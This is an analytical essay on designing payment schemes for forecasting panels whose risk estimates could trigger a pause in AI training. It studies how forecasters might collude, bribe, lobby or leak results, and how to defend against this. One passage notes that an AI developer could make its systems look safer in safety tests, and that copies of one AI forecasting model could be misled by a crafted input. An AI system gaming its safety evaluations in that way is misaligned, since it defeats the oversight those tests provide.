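Most of the guarantees so far cover one person deciding whether to lie while everyone else is honest. They don't cover a *coalition*, a group of forecasters who agree on their reports in advance. Most also assume that forecasters care only about their payments, but an *interested forecaster* gains or loses from the pause itself. An employee of an AI company might own shares that would fall during a pause, and a campaigner might have spent years calling for one.

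Some coalitions want to raise their payments and don't care whether training pauses. Others will accept lower payments to cause or block the pause. The organiser can discourage interested forecasters by paying more per point, because lying then costs them more, but this also makes collusion for payment more profitable.

### One forecaster with something to gain

Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who moves her report ten percentage points away from her belief expects to lose 0.01 points, or $10, even if the event resolves. The adjusted lottery and the corrected test payments leave that average loss unchanged. She will make the move if it is worth more than $10 to her in some other way.

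The influence she can buy depends on how the organiser combines the reports. Suppose the organiser takes the average and, given the other reports, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20% and 30%. Adding ten points to her report raises the average by a tenth of a point, which raises the chance of a pause by one percentage point. If she would gain $10,000 from a pause, that is worth $100 to her. She does best to exaggerate by fifty points, which costs her $250 and is worth $500. If she believes the risk is 20%, she will report 70%.

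With a median, she gains nothing by exaggerating that much, because a report of 25% counts towards the trigger as much as one of 100%. But lying becomes cheaper, because someone who believes 20% only has to report 25%, at an expected cost of $2.50. If her report has a one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding whether the trigger is met, any stake above $250 makes the lie worthwhile.

A coalition is much more likely than a lone forecaster to decide whether there is a pause. Suppose 40 of the 100 forecasters honestly put the risk at 25% or more, and another 11 believe it is 20%. Those 11 can cause a pause by raising their reports to 25%, at a combined cost of $27.50.

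### Deducting what a forecaster gains from the decision

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, suggests cancelling the outside interest through the payment. In his example, a mayor uses a weather forecast to decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or hire a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the owner of the hall, so she has a reason to predict rain. Boutilier's *compensation rule* takes an ordinary proper score and subtracts the forecaster's own benefit from the decision. With the quadratic rule, this is

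payment = 1 − (p − y)² − b

where b is her benefit, in points, from whatever the mayor decides. Since she also receives b from the decision itself, the two cancel, and she is left with the ordinary score. Boutilier proves that a payment rule keeps such a forecaster honest only if it has this form, a proper score minus her benefit. She doesn't have to know the trigger beforehand, as long as the organiser promises to deduct the right amount for the decision that follows.

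For the deduction to work, the organiser has to know the forecaster's benefit from each decision and observe the outcome whichever decision follows. The mayor can see whether it rained in either case. After a pause, however, the organiser can't see whether the harm would have occurred, so the deduction has to be combined with a substitute such as the corrected test payment.

The deduction can also leave a forecaster owing the organiser money. If she would gain $5,000 from a pause and reports 30%, with an ordinary score of about $790, she would owe about $4,210 after the pause, so she would probably refuse to join the panel. The organiser could add $5,000 to every payment, but would then pay her $5,000 on top of her score whenever training continues. Someone who would lose $20,000 from a pause would need an extra $20,000 after one. Boutilier finds that to be sure a forecaster will take part,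 whatever she expects to happen without her, the organiser may have to offer as much as the full difference in value to her between the best and worst decisions. A hundred forecasters with $20,000 each at stake could cost $2 million.

He recommends choosing experts whose interests are small or match the organiser's, or who can't refuse, such as employees whose manager requires a forecast. Choosing people with small interests seems the most practical for a pause, although it excludes many of the people who know the most about AI systems.

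Interests are also hard to measure. Someone who would lose $20,000 from a pause could claim she would lose $50,000. If the organiser believed her, she would gain $30,000 from a pause and so have a new reason to cause one. Convictions are even harder to measure, and no deduction could offset the interest of a forecaster who believes a pause would save millions of lives.

Boutilier works out how much damage this uncertainty can do. Suppose the organiser knows that each benefit lies within a range no more than $10 wide and always deducts the midpoint. The forecaster can then gain at most $10 by misreporting. If she is paid $1,000 a point, her report will be within ten percentage points of her belief. With a $90 range, it could be 30 percentage points away. With a $1,000 range, the organiser could keep the limit at ten percentage points by paying $100,000 a point, but if everyone believed and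 reported 30%, the average bill for the panel would be $7.9 million.

In Boutilier's defence, errors close to the trigger should do the least harm. If developers chose 25% because the costs and benefits of a pause balance there, they lose little by pausing at a true risk of 23%. This also means the penalty for lying only needs to be steep near the trigger. The organiser could add a side bet for anyone who reports 25% or more, paying them $7,500 if training would have led to harm and charging them $2,500 if it wouldn't. Someone who believes 20% then expects to lose an extra $500 by reporting 25%, compared with $2.50 without the bet. If the earlier laboratory test were used to settle the bet, the organiser would pay about $10,357 after a positive result and collect about $3,929 after a negative one.

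Hiding the trigger also helps, though Boutilier points out that this only reduces the incentive to lie. If developers set a secret trigger somewhere between 20% and 30%, a forecaster who believes 20% must report 30% to be sure of crossing it, which raises her cost from $2.50 to $10. The public would then have to trust the developers to keep their promise without being able to see its terms.

### How many people it takes to profit from peer prediction

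In the peer prediction example, everyone on the panel earns more if they all always say "high" than if they are all honest. Han and Tao calculate how many members have to agree to do this before their payments rise, assuming that they agree before seeing any evidence and that everyone outside the coalition is honest.

A member who always says "high" earns 0.92 when the organiser compares her with another member, and 0.52 on average when the organiser compares her with an honest forecaster. With k members out of 100, her average is

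[0.92(k − 1) + 0.52(100 − k)] / 99.

An honest panel earns 0.627 each.

| Members who always say "high" | Average payment per member | Change from an honest panel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $556 | −$70 |
| 27 | $625 | −$2 |
| 28 | $629 | +$2 |
| 40 | $678 | +$51 |
| 100 | $920 | +$293 |

In Han and Tao's worked example, a group needs at least 28 people to gain by colluding. The paper gives 27, but by their theorem that is the largest group that can't gain. Using a logarithmic rule instead of the quadratic one raises the minimum only to 29.

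A coalition just large enough to profit is also unstable. In a group of 28, a member who receives a low signal would earn about $58 more by secretly reporting it. But if a forecaster expects at least 34 others to say "high" whatever their signals, she does better by saying "high" too, even with a low signal. The agreement then needs no enforcement, and outside forecasters who know about it have a reason to copy it. Keeping reports secret stops members from checking on each other, so it protects the organiser against coalitions of 28 to 34 but not larger ones.

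Han and Tao also consider more cautious people, who join a coalition only if they won't lose on average, whichever signal they receive. Such a coalition needs 45 members. But these thresholds hold only if members don't compare evidence before reporting. Han and Tao note that if members can compare evidence, even a small group may have reason to report dishonestly. Their example is a website that gives workers 30 seconds to answer, whereas a panel might deliberate for weeks.

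Forecasters who collude to raise their payments can cause a pause that nobody wanted. In the earlier example, the organiser put the risk at 16% if 67 forecasters said "high" and at 57% if 68 did. If training is harmless, 45% of forecasters receive high signals. If 42 forecasters colluded by always saying "high" and the other 58 were honest, the organiser would see about 68 "high" reports, and each colluder would be about $59 better off than on an honest panel.

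### Adding an outside stake

A coalition that wants the pause can be much smaller, because its members don't need to profit from the payments. Ten people who always say "high" lose about $70 each. If together they raise the chance of a pause by ten percentage points, colluding is worthwhile for anyone who would gain more than about $700 from one. If they raise it by only one point, each would have to gain about $7,000, which is still modest compared with what a year's pause could mean for an employee with shares or a rival company free to keep training.

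Ten colluders can change the result only if it is already close. If honest reports would have given 63 "highs", five false ones are enough to reach the threshold of 68. If training is harmless and the signals are independent, honest reports would give about 45, and ten colluders would almost never raise that to 68.

Blocking a justified pause takes about half the 42 people needed to cause an unjustified one, but they lose money by doing it. If training would lead to harm, 85% of forecasters receive high signals. About 21 members would have to say "low" whatever they saw to bring the number of "high" reports down to 67, and each would lose about $159. The total is around $3,350, which a developer facing a year's pause could easily reimburse.

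The organiser can multiply all payments by a hundred, which raises the cost of collusion for each member of a group of ten from $70 to about $7,000. But each member of a coalition of 40 would then gain $5,100 instead of $51. The organiser can avoid this trade-off by recruiting forecasters who don't know each other and verifying that each is a separate person, since without those checks one person could register 28 times.

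### Lying about the predictions in Bayesian truth serum

The truth serum rewards answers that are more common than predicted, so a coalition can raise its score by lowering its predictions, without changing its answers. In the earlier example, 30 of the hundred forecasters answer "yes", everyone predicts 20%, and each "yes" gets a total score of 0.38. Suppose the 30 agree to predict 1% instead. The geometric mean of the predictions falls from 20% to about 8.1%, which raises their information score from 0.41 to 1.30. Their inaccurate predictions score −0.78, but their total still rises to 0.53, and each gains about $149.

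Because the payments sum to zero, the money comes from the 70 people who answered "no". Their average loss grows from $162 to $226, although they did nothing wrong.

Keeping predictions secret is a strong defence. If one of the 30 privately goes back to predicting 20%, she improves her prediction score by $750 and lowers her information score by only about $30. Every member of the coalition has the same incentive, so the agreement should collapse unless members can see each other's predictions or punish each other later. The organiser can also refuse predictions below 10%, which reduces the gain from $149 to $82 but prevents honest predictions that low. Replacing the geometric mean with a median would make the 30 false predictions harmless, but the proof that honesty pays wouldn't automatically apply.

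A coalition that wants the pause will change its answers. Suppose the question is whether the risk is at least 25%, and 21 people who would honestly have said "no" say "yes". The number of "yes" answers rises from 30 to 51, so the panel triggers a pause. If everyone still predicts that 20% will say "yes", each "yes" earns about $699 in total, up from $377 without the false answers. The formula rewards a surprisingly common answer whether the forecasters giving it are alarmed or lying. The bonus disappears if the other forecasters suspect the plot and predict the extra "yes" answers, but then the people who honestly said "yes" lose their reward too.

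### Friends on the other team

Under reciprocal scoring, two friends on different teams could agree on a number and skip the research. To reduce this risk, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, watching how forecasters reason about the questions, and using more than two teams. With more than two teams, the organiser could score people against the other teams' combined forecast or against randomly chosen members of those teams.

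Two friends can hardly move the median of a team of fifty, but a larger coalition can. Suppose honest reports on both teams are spread evenly from 0% to 40%, so each median is 20%. If eleven colluders on each team report 26%, both medians rise to a little over 25%, which causes a pause. The colluders earn within a few cents of the full $1,000, while an honest forecaster who reports 20% earns about $3 less.

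Hiding the teams prevents the colluders from placing themselves evenly, but it barely raises their costs. In the worst case for them, all 22 land on the same team. The other team's median then stays at 20%, so each colluder loses $3.60. The pooled median still passes 25%, because it uses the same hundred reports however the teams are divided. Anonymous teams therefore protect the payments better than the decision. To protect the decision, the organiser needs to keep the forecasters from finding each other, or make small lies near the trigger much more expensive.

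### The last word in a self-resolving market

The last few traders in a self-resolving market receive a flat fee, so the last one loses nothing by setting the final forecast to whatever number benefits a friend.

Suppose an early trader moves the market from 20% to 60%. She earns about $382 if an accomplice trades last and also says 60%, but loses about $335 if an honest trader trades last and moves the forecast back to 20%. To break even, she needs an accomplice to trade last about 47% of the time. Because the market closes at random, a coalition of ten among a hundred traders would fall far short of that. Someone trading under fifty false names could reach it, so this defence depends on verified identities.

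Random closing works less well against a trader who wants the pause. Suppose the market stands at 20% and has a 1% chance of closing after each report, and the final forecast decides whether training pauses. The trader moves it to 25%. She loses $7 if later traders move it back and enough of them follow for the organiser to score her. With the 31 unscored traders from the earlier example, her expected loss is about $5. She also has a 1% chance of being last and causing the pause by herself, so she expects to profit if the pause is worth more than about $510 to her.

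Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts to make payments less erratic, and the same change would reduce one trader's power over the pause. The organiser could also base the pause on the median of the last twenty forecasts. Reserving the last places for trusted people instead would keep outsiders from taking them, but anyone who wants to influence the pause would know whom to approach. If two separate markets settle on each other's forecasts, a coalition has to recruit in both.

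### Lobbying the adjudicators and leaking the test

When the organiser uses a proxy, forecasters can report honestly and still try to influence the result that sets their pay. Under the weighted payment described earlier, a forecaster who reported 30% earns $790 if the adjudicators also say 30%, but $910 if they say zero. Everyone who reported less than 50% earns more as the adjudicators' estimate falls. A panel whose unanimous forecast of 30% caused a pause could gain $12,000 in total by persuading the adjudicators that there had never been any danger.

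The simpler formula, which pays forecasters for being close to the adjudicators' estimate, gives the panel a reason to lobby for its own number instead. Under both formulas, forecasters have a stake in what the adjudicators decide.

Developers may have more to gain than the panel, because a finding that the pause was unnecessary would make the next pause harder to justify. The organiser can choose several adjudicators by lot after the panel reports, keep their names secret, forbid contact with forecasters and developers, and use the median of their estimates. A coalition would then have to find and persuade more than half of them.

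For a sealed laboratory test, the equivalent danger is that the result leaks. A forecaster who believes the risk is 30%, and reports that, receives $396 if the test is positive. If she learns beforehand that it is positive, she can report 100% and receive $1,286. Learning that the result is negative is worth less, about $176, because an honest report of 30% already pays well in that case. If the leak reaches many forecasters, the panel's forecast will jump towards 100% or zero, and the organiser may mistake one test result for dozens of independent judgements. The laboratory could avoid this by sealing the system and choosing the test questions at random after the panel has reported, so there is no result to leak.

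### When voters decide how a bet resolves

Prediction markets on cryptocurrency networks already let people vote on outcomes they have a stake in. Polymarket, a large betting platform, uses UMA when somebody challenges a result. Holders of the UMA token vote on what happened, and people with more tokens have more votes.

In March 2025, this system settled a market on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's proposed mineral deal. According to Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, people had spent $7 million on the market. It resolved as "yes" although the two governments had reached no agreement. After a challenge, a holder of many tokens cast a large number of votes for "yes", and the result stood.

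Malwa (2025) reports that Polymarket called the resolution unexpected and premature, because nobody had confirmed a deal. But it denied that this was a "market failure" justifying refunds and stood by UMA's voting process. It promised clearer rules and asked users how to prevent similar problems. Jakobson, in *Polymarket’s $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, treats the case as evidence of a flaw in the voting system.

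The case shows that payments can follow a vote even when the operator thinks the vote came too early, though a large holder's vote for a wrong answer doesn't prove that the holder had bet on it. A panel with one vote for each verified person avoids bulk vote buying. It still needs a written appeals procedure, because forecasters who lose a disputed finding will ask for one.

Colluders don't have to know or trust each other if someone offers them a bribe. In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described how this could work. Suppose voters earn $1,000 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker promises to pay $1,010 to anyone who votes "yes" if "no" wins. A "yes" voter then earns $1,000 if "yes" wins and $1,010 if "no" wins, while a "no" voter earns nothing if "yes" wins and $1,000 if "no" wins. Voting "yes" is better in both cases,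 so everyone does it, "yes" wins, and the attacker pays nothing.

In this example, the attacker has to convince voters that they have about $49,500, enough to cover 49 losing votes. The same attack is much cheaper against reciprocal scoring. Suppose both medians would honestly be 20%, and the attacker wants everyone to report 26%. A forecaster who reports 26% alone loses $3.60. The attacker promises $4 to anyone who reports 26% if the other team's median stays at 20%. Each forecaster then does better by reporting 26%, whether or not the others go along, and the attacker never needs more than $400.

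A bribe of this kind only works if the attacker can check who complied. The organiser should therefore keep individual reports secret permanently and let forecasters revise them privately until the deadline, so that a screenshot doesn't prove what someone finally submitted. Public rankings of individual forecasters would let the attacker infer roughly what each one reported.

### Members whom no payment would deter

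All of these coalitions respond to money in some way, but a few people might want to disrupt the panel whatever it costs them. In a 2021 paper, Schoenebeck and colleagues look for peer prediction schemes that still work when an adversary controls a fixed share of the participants. Han and Tao contrast this adversary with their own profit-seeking colluders.

Against saboteurs, how the organiser combines forecasts matters more than the payment. Suppose 90 honest forecasters report probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 40%, and ten saboteurs report 100%. The average rises from 20% to 28% and triggers a pause, while the median rises only to about 22%. The median offers less protection when honest forecasts are closely divided around the trigger. Saboteurs can also win over honest colleagues during team discussions, which no formula for combining the reports will prevent.

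### A shift that everybody shares

A median offers no protection if the whole panel shifts its reports together. Suppose a hundred forecasters believe the risk is 18%, but all of them report 28%, which causes a pause. Under reciprocal scoring, each report is as close to the other team's median as it would have been if everyone had reported 18%, so every forecaster is paid the same.

Collusion doesn't require the whole panel. If 26 members of each fifty-person team report 28%, both medians become 28%. Those 52 people each earn the full $1,000, and the 48 who honestly report 18% lose $10 each. If the organiser instead compares each person with every other person and averages the squared differences, a partial coalition does lose money. If ten people shift their reports by ten points, they lose about $9 each. If ninety do, they lose about $1 each, and if all hundred do, they lose nothing.

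Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, prove a similar result for a system that pays landowners to store carbon in soil. Several models estimate the carbon from soil measurements, and the scheme pays each model's operator for predicting the others' estimates. If all the operators add the same amount to their estimates, the landowner receives more money and no operator's payment changes. Any smaller coalition pays a penalty. Song and colleagues conclude that a working system needs sealed reports and protection against people using several identities.

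A landowner can also cause a shared shift without colluding with any operator. Most of the models estimate more carbon when soil is dry, so the owner can raise their estimates by drying the site before the measurement. If every model responds to dryness by the same amount, the reports look exactly as they would if the soil held more carbon. Song and colleagues prove that no rule that uses only the reports and pays more for higher carbon readings can then deter the owner.

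Similarly, if all hundred forecasters on the panel rely on tests that an AI developer runs, the developer could make its systems look safer in those tests, and every honest forecaster would lower her estimate. The forecasters would still agree with each other, so peer prediction and reciprocal scoring would pay them as usual. A panel of copies of one AI forecasting model would have the same weakness if somebody found an input that misled the model.

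Song and colleagues solve this by using models that respond to dryness by different amounts. If the models that respond most show the largest increase, the organiser can estimate how much of the increase came from drying and subtract it. For the panel, half the forecasters could see only the developer's tests and the other half only records of incidents among its customers. Suppose both halves would honestly put the risk at 30%. If the developer manipulates the tests, the first half's estimate might fall to 10% while the second's stays at 30%, whereas a real improvement in safety should lower both.

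The soil results suggest that this test would be poor at detecting manipulation. Song and colleagues ran eight models on 37,280 European soil measurements to measure each one's accuracy and how much simulated moisture changed its estimates. In simulations based on those figures, ordinary ways of combining the estimates overstated carbon by up to 57% under the strongest manipulation, while the corrected method was off by only 1.3% on average. But its individual estimates were much noisier, missing by 57% on average when the landowner was honest, compared with 24% for the best simple method. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would catch a manipulation equal to a fifth of the true carbon level less than 8% of the time.

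The correction also requires knowing in advance how strongly each model responds to moisture. Nobody has comparable figures for how AI forecasters respond to a manipulated safety test. Two groups with different evidence may also honestly disagree by twenty points. A gap between them would justify an investigation, perhaps with a spot check by people outside the panel, but it wouldn't show which group was right.

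## Combining the schemes and testing them before a pause depends on them

No payment scheme protects a panel against every kind of lie, so an organiser will usually have to combine several. The best combination depends on the harm, the forecasters and what the organiser can still observe once training stops.

### An order for the choices

The organiser should first find out whether a pause would leave any outcomes to observe. Real outcomes are the best basis for payment because forecasters can't change them by agreeing with each other. If a pause wouldn't affect the harm, ordinary scoring works. If it would, but society could absorb the harm in a few cases, developers can exempt some training from the pause at random.

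When no dangerous training can go ahead, the organiser needs a proxy that forecasters can't influence and whose error rates are known. If there is no such proxy, the panel may still be able to answer similar questions that will resolve. Paying forecasters for agreeing with each other is the last resort, because they can agree on an answer whether or not it is accurate.

Under any scheme, the organiser also has to ask how much forecasters would gain or lose from a pause and how many of them could coordinate. These questions matter most when payment depends on the panel's own reports.

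| What the organiser finds | Main basis for payment |
|---|---|
| A pause wouldn't affect the harm | Ordinary quadratic scoring |
| A pause would prevent the harm, but a few exemptions are tolerable | Outcomes of randomly exempted training, with scores divided by the chance of exemption |
| No exemption is tolerable, but there is a sound proxy | Corrected payments from a sealed test |
| There is no sound proxy, but many similar questions will resolve and forecasters can't tell which one carries the trigger | Spot checks, with fixed pay for unchecked answers |
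| Only the panel's own reports are available, stakes are small and few members could coordinate | Reciprocal scoring between two teams |
| Only the panel's own reports are available, and stakes are large or coordination is easy | A flat fee, with the forecast as advice instead of an automatic trigger |

Adding a trusted member to the panel can help, but it may not prevent collusion. In *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure*, Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues (2025) study networks in which observers report on facts such as a server's location. If there is any chance that one observer is honest no matter what, honest reporting becomes the only equilibrium of their mechanism. But they also find that, in general, no mechanism in their setting can resist collusion, so they suggest dealing with it by other means, such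 as restricting who can join.

### Spot checks and the 2016 result

In a spot check, the organiser compares some of a forecaster's answers with the truth and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose research on a question costs her c, and a researched answer earns g more than a careless one if the organiser checks it. She will do the research if the chance of a check is at least c/g. If research costs $30 and earns her $150 more when checked, the organiser has to check at least 20% of answers.

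Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that replacing the fixed amount with peer prediction can make matters worse, even though the change is meant to give forecasters a reason to work on unchecked answers too. (Gao also led the Halloween experiment.) Their main example is students who mark each other's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, or glance at its length and formatting. Everybody sees these the same way, so students can agree on a mark without reading anything.

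Suppose the organiser pays $100 whenever an unchecked answer matches a colleague's, and a forecaster's colleagues all copy the same newspaper headline. If she copies it too, she always matches them. If she does the research, she matches them only half the time, so she earns $50 less on average whenever there is no check. With the numbers above, the organiser now has to check 40% of answers before research is worth the forecaster's effort.

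The organiser could let copying headlines remain an equilibrium and only ensure that the whole panel earns more by working honestly. If honest forecasters match 70% of the time, this requires checking a third of answers, which is still more than 20%. Gao and colleagues prove that the ranking holds for every peer-prediction scheme they knew of that doesn't require the organiser to know how evidence is distributed. They also report that a large class used spot checks with fixed pay effectively over three years.

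Their standard is demanding, though. If a forecaster could count on her colleagues to do the research, matching their answers would itself reward her for working, and checking about 8% of answers would be enough. Peer prediction makes things worse only if the organiser has to worry about lazy agreement.

The proof also assumes that getting good evidence takes effort, while noticing a shared clue with no bearing on the truth takes none. It assumes that the teaching assistants who do the checking can make mistakes but aren't biased, and that the organiser wants to minimise checks and doesn't care what the rewards cost. That last assumption is more realistic when the rewards are marks than when they are money.

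Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) are more favourable to peer prediction in *Spot Check Equivalence*. They simulated 50 workers labelling 500 items, with five workers on each item and pay based on rank. At a moderate level of effort, simply rewarding matching answers motivated work more cheaply than checking 60% of answers and ranking workers on the results. The researchers say this refutes, or at least qualifies, the 2016 claim. But the simulated workers always report what they find, and they have no clue they could coordinate on without doing the work. The simulation therefore shows that comparing answers can measure effort when nobody is trying to cheat, which an organiser can't assume about a panel with a stake in the pause.

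### Why forecasters mustn't recognise the trigger question

Gao and colleagues also assume that people use the same strategy on every item and that the chance of a check doesn't depend on their answers. A pause could make either assumption false.

Suppose the panel answers twenty questions at $50 a point each. Nineteen will resolve, and the answer to the other can trigger a pause. A forecaster who wants a pause but can't tell which question triggers it has to raise all twenty answers by ten points, which costs her $9.50 on average. If she can narrow it down to two, she raises only those and loses 50 cents on average. If she knows which question it is, she can raise that answer alone and lose nothing.

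If every high forecast leads to a pause, the organiser can never check one against an outcome, even if the question is hidden. The organiser also needs decoys, which are questions that resolve even when the panel's forecast is above 25%. These could be about past AI systems, described in anonymous case files and mixed with a file on the current one.

The decoys would be hard to make convincing because developers have publicly promised to pause over a particular harm, and experts would probably recognise a leading system from its description. The decoys also can't all be about disasters that never happened, or forecasters will learn to answer 0%. Some would have to be about smaller incidents that did happen, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's network.

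If the organiser can't hide the trigger question, they can still use spot checks to reward general effort and help identify skilled forecasters. But spot checks can't discourage forecasters from lying about the pause, so the organiser needs to score the trigger question another way.

### A mixed budget for the hundred forecasters

As an untested illustration, each forecaster could have a total of $1,000 a point at stake: $500 on ten questions that will resolve, $400 on the sealed laboratory test and $100 on the other team's median. The test and the median both score the trigger forecast, and the organiser pays all three parts whether or not training pauses.

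The last column of the table uses the earlier example in which developers average the forecasts and a ten-point exaggeration raises the chance of a pause by one percentage point.

| Part of the budget | Stake per point | Expected loss from moving the trigger forecast ten points | Gain from a pause at which the move breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten questions that resolve | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| Sealed test | $400 | $4 | $400 |
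| Other team's median | $100 | $1 | $100 |
| Total | $1,000 | $5 | $500 |

The $1 loss applies when she expects the other team's median to equal her own belief. If a coalition moves that median too, the loss disappears and the break-even gain falls to $400.

Smaller lies are profitable even for people with less to gain from a pause. A five-point exaggeration costs $1.25 and is profitable for anyone who would gain more than $250 from a pause. In the earlier example where developers use the median, the break-even gain falls from $250 to $125.

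Many people who work on AI have much more than $500 at stake. Putting the whole budget on the sealed test would raise the break-even gain for a ten-point lie only to $1,000. Raising it to $10,000 would require the test to carry $10,000 a point, and the panel could then cost up to $1.57 million. Excluding people with large stakes is much cheaper.

Mixing does limit the damage when one part gives forecasters a reason to misreport. Someone who believes 30% but expects the other team's median to be 20% would report 20% under reciprocal scoring alone. With this split, her best report on the trigger question is

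(400 × 30% + 100 × 20%) / 500 = 28%.

Even this small pull can matter near the trigger. If she believes 26%, her best report is 24.8%, just under the level that triggers a pause. When the panel is deeply divided, the organiser should probably drop the reciprocal part and add its share to the test's.

Half the budget goes to the questions that resolve, to reward research and build a record of who forecasts well. These questions don't discourage forecasters from lying about the trigger. An organiser who already has a skilled panel could reasonably move some of that money to the test as well.

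The organiser can add $114 for each forecaster to prevent negative payments from the test. The bill for the whole panel then can't exceed about $123,000.

### Prizes for the top few

Organisers often prefer one large prize to a hundred small payments because it attracts more attention and is easier to administer. But a prize for the best score rewards exaggeration even if the scoring rule is strictly proper.

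Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters who put an event at 80% and 90%. If both are honest, the one who says 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. Real contestants do something similar. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he had modelled what his rivals were likely to submit, then looked for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

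In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a contest with five questions and 30 rivals. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% when distorting two answers. The benefit of distorting a single answer was much smaller once the contest had about ten questions, but a panel deciding on one pause may have fewer questions than that. If most members expect no harm, forecasting a disaster is a good way to stand out, and a few such forecasts could push the panel's average over the trigger for a pause.

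Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten forecaster on Metaculus who comments less, especially in tournaments with prize money, because sharing helps rivals. Less sharing would be particularly harmful under reciprocal scoring, which relies on teams discussing their evidence.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best unless it picks the winner partly by chance. Their solution is a lottery among n forecasters:

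chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The scores lie between 0 and 1. With a hundred forecasters and a $100,000 prize, each forecaster starts with a 1% chance of winning. Misreporting by ten percentage points lowers a forecaster's expected winnings by $10, the same as if the organiser had paid everyone $1,000 per point of score. The lottery can use the sealed test if the organiser rescales the corrected payments to between 0 and 1, but the same misreport then lowers expected winnings by only about $6.

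The drawback is that even a perfect forecaster never has more than a 2% chance of winning. For organisers who want the prize to go to the best forecaster, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster almost always wins, but questions about AI in the same year are unlikely to be independent.

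Forecasters on the panel will avoid uncertain questions if the organiser ranks them by average error and lets them choose which questions to answer. Someone with an average squared error of 0.09 should expect answering any question whose true probability is between 10% and 90% to raise that average, even if she knows the probability exactly. Everyone on the panel therefore has to answer the trigger question.

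The other problem arises when a question can resolve early, as a question about harm within twelve months does if the harm occurs. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform, averaged errors only over the days a question had been open. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise won't happen all year. An early forecast counts for much more if the event occurs, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 74% early on. A panel scored this way could trigger a pause even if it believed the risk was a small fraction of the agreed level. Dividing the total error by the question's planned length gives each day's forecast the same weight whatever happens, which removes the incentive to exaggerate.

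### A rehearsal with paid manipulators

Before developers tie a pause to the panel's forecast, the organiser can test the scheme on questions whose answers only the organiser knows, such as unpublished safety test results. On some panels, the organiser would secretly pay members to push the forecast over the trigger or keep it below.

The closest existing experiments cover only parts of this. Weaver and Prelec paid people to claim knowledge they didn't have, but those people weren't trying to change a group's decision. Lehmann describes a 2025 experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee in which participants had to identify which of two boxes of marbles was the correct one, and could draw a marble from it by doing an extra, unpaid task. People who bet on the true answer did the most extra tasks, people whose pay depended on other participants' choices did fewer, and people with flat pay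 did the fewest. A rehearsal could similarly measure effort by counting the documents each forecaster opens.

The organiser should run panels with and without manipulators, under both the proposed scheme and a flat fee. All participants should know beforehand that some colleagues might be working against them, since members of a real panel would suspect the same. In some panels, the manipulators should be able to talk to each other.

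The manipulators' bonuses in a rehearsal should be in the same proportion to the forecasting payments as they would be in the real panel. If the real panel would earn $1,000 a point and some members would gain $10,000 from a pause, a rehearsal that pays $50 a point should offer each manipulator $500.

The organiser should also give one honest forecaster important evidence that nobody else has, and see whether she reports it.

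| What to measure | Result that should stop adoption |
|---|---|
| Wrong decisions without manipulators | No fewer than with a flat fee |
| Wrong decisions with ten manipulators | A rise of more than ten percentage points |
| Whether forecasters report evidence that only they have | Most leave it out of their forecasts |
| How often forecasters identify the trigger question among twenty | Clearly more than the 5% expected from guessing |
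| Forecasting payments, excluding bonuses | Manipulators earn more than honest members |

The ten-point limit is a judgement, and the organiser should fix it before seeing any results. If an undisturbed panel decides wrongly on 10% of questions, the organiser needs about 200 questions under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. Detecting a rise to 30% takes only about 60 under each. Both figures assume that errors on different questions are independent, so a real rehearsal might need more.

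A scheme that fails the rehearsal would probably do worse when millions of dollars depend on the result. Passing the rehearsal is weaker evidence, because $500 may not make people as inventive as the chance to stop a rival company for a year.

### Judging the panel after a real pause

Once a pause begins, critics will say it was unnecessary, and no outcome can settle the argument. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether the public could at least learn who was better informed. In his model, a decision maker repeatedly chooses an action while a rival recommends one. The public sees only the result of the action taken, and each side wants to convince the public that it is better informed.

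Here the decision maker would be the developers and their panel, and the rival would be a critic who opposes the pause. Pausing is a safe action with a known result, while continuing is risky. Babichenko proves that no test based on average scores can reliably identify the better-informed side if the critic speaks only after the developers have decided.

Such a test does exist if the critic has to commit first. It scores the critic's advice only when training continues. But suppose the critic wrongly says that training is safe and the developers know better. They can prove the critic wrong only by continuing training and letting the accident happen, so the test can work only by rewarding them for decisions they know to be dangerous.

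Judging people by what they would honestly choose doesn't solve the problem either. Babichenko gives an example that fits a series of pause decisions. In a third of cases both sides favour a pause, and in a third the developers pause against the critic's advice. In the remaining third both favour continuing, which goes well 80% of the time. The public would see the same record whether the critic knew more and continuing would have gone well in 80% of the disputed cases, or the developers knew more and it would have gone well in only 40% of them.

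A better approach is to ask both sides to forecast the results of whatever action the developers take, and compare their squared errors. Babichenko shows that this can identify the better-informed side over many decisions without encouraging bad decisions. For a pause, the panel and its critics could forecast how many serious incidents existing AI models will cause during the twelve months, whether every developer will keep its promise to stop, and how far developers outside the agreement will advance. All these questions resolve while training is paused. Critics should submit their forecasts before the pause starts, so that they can't base them on how it is going.

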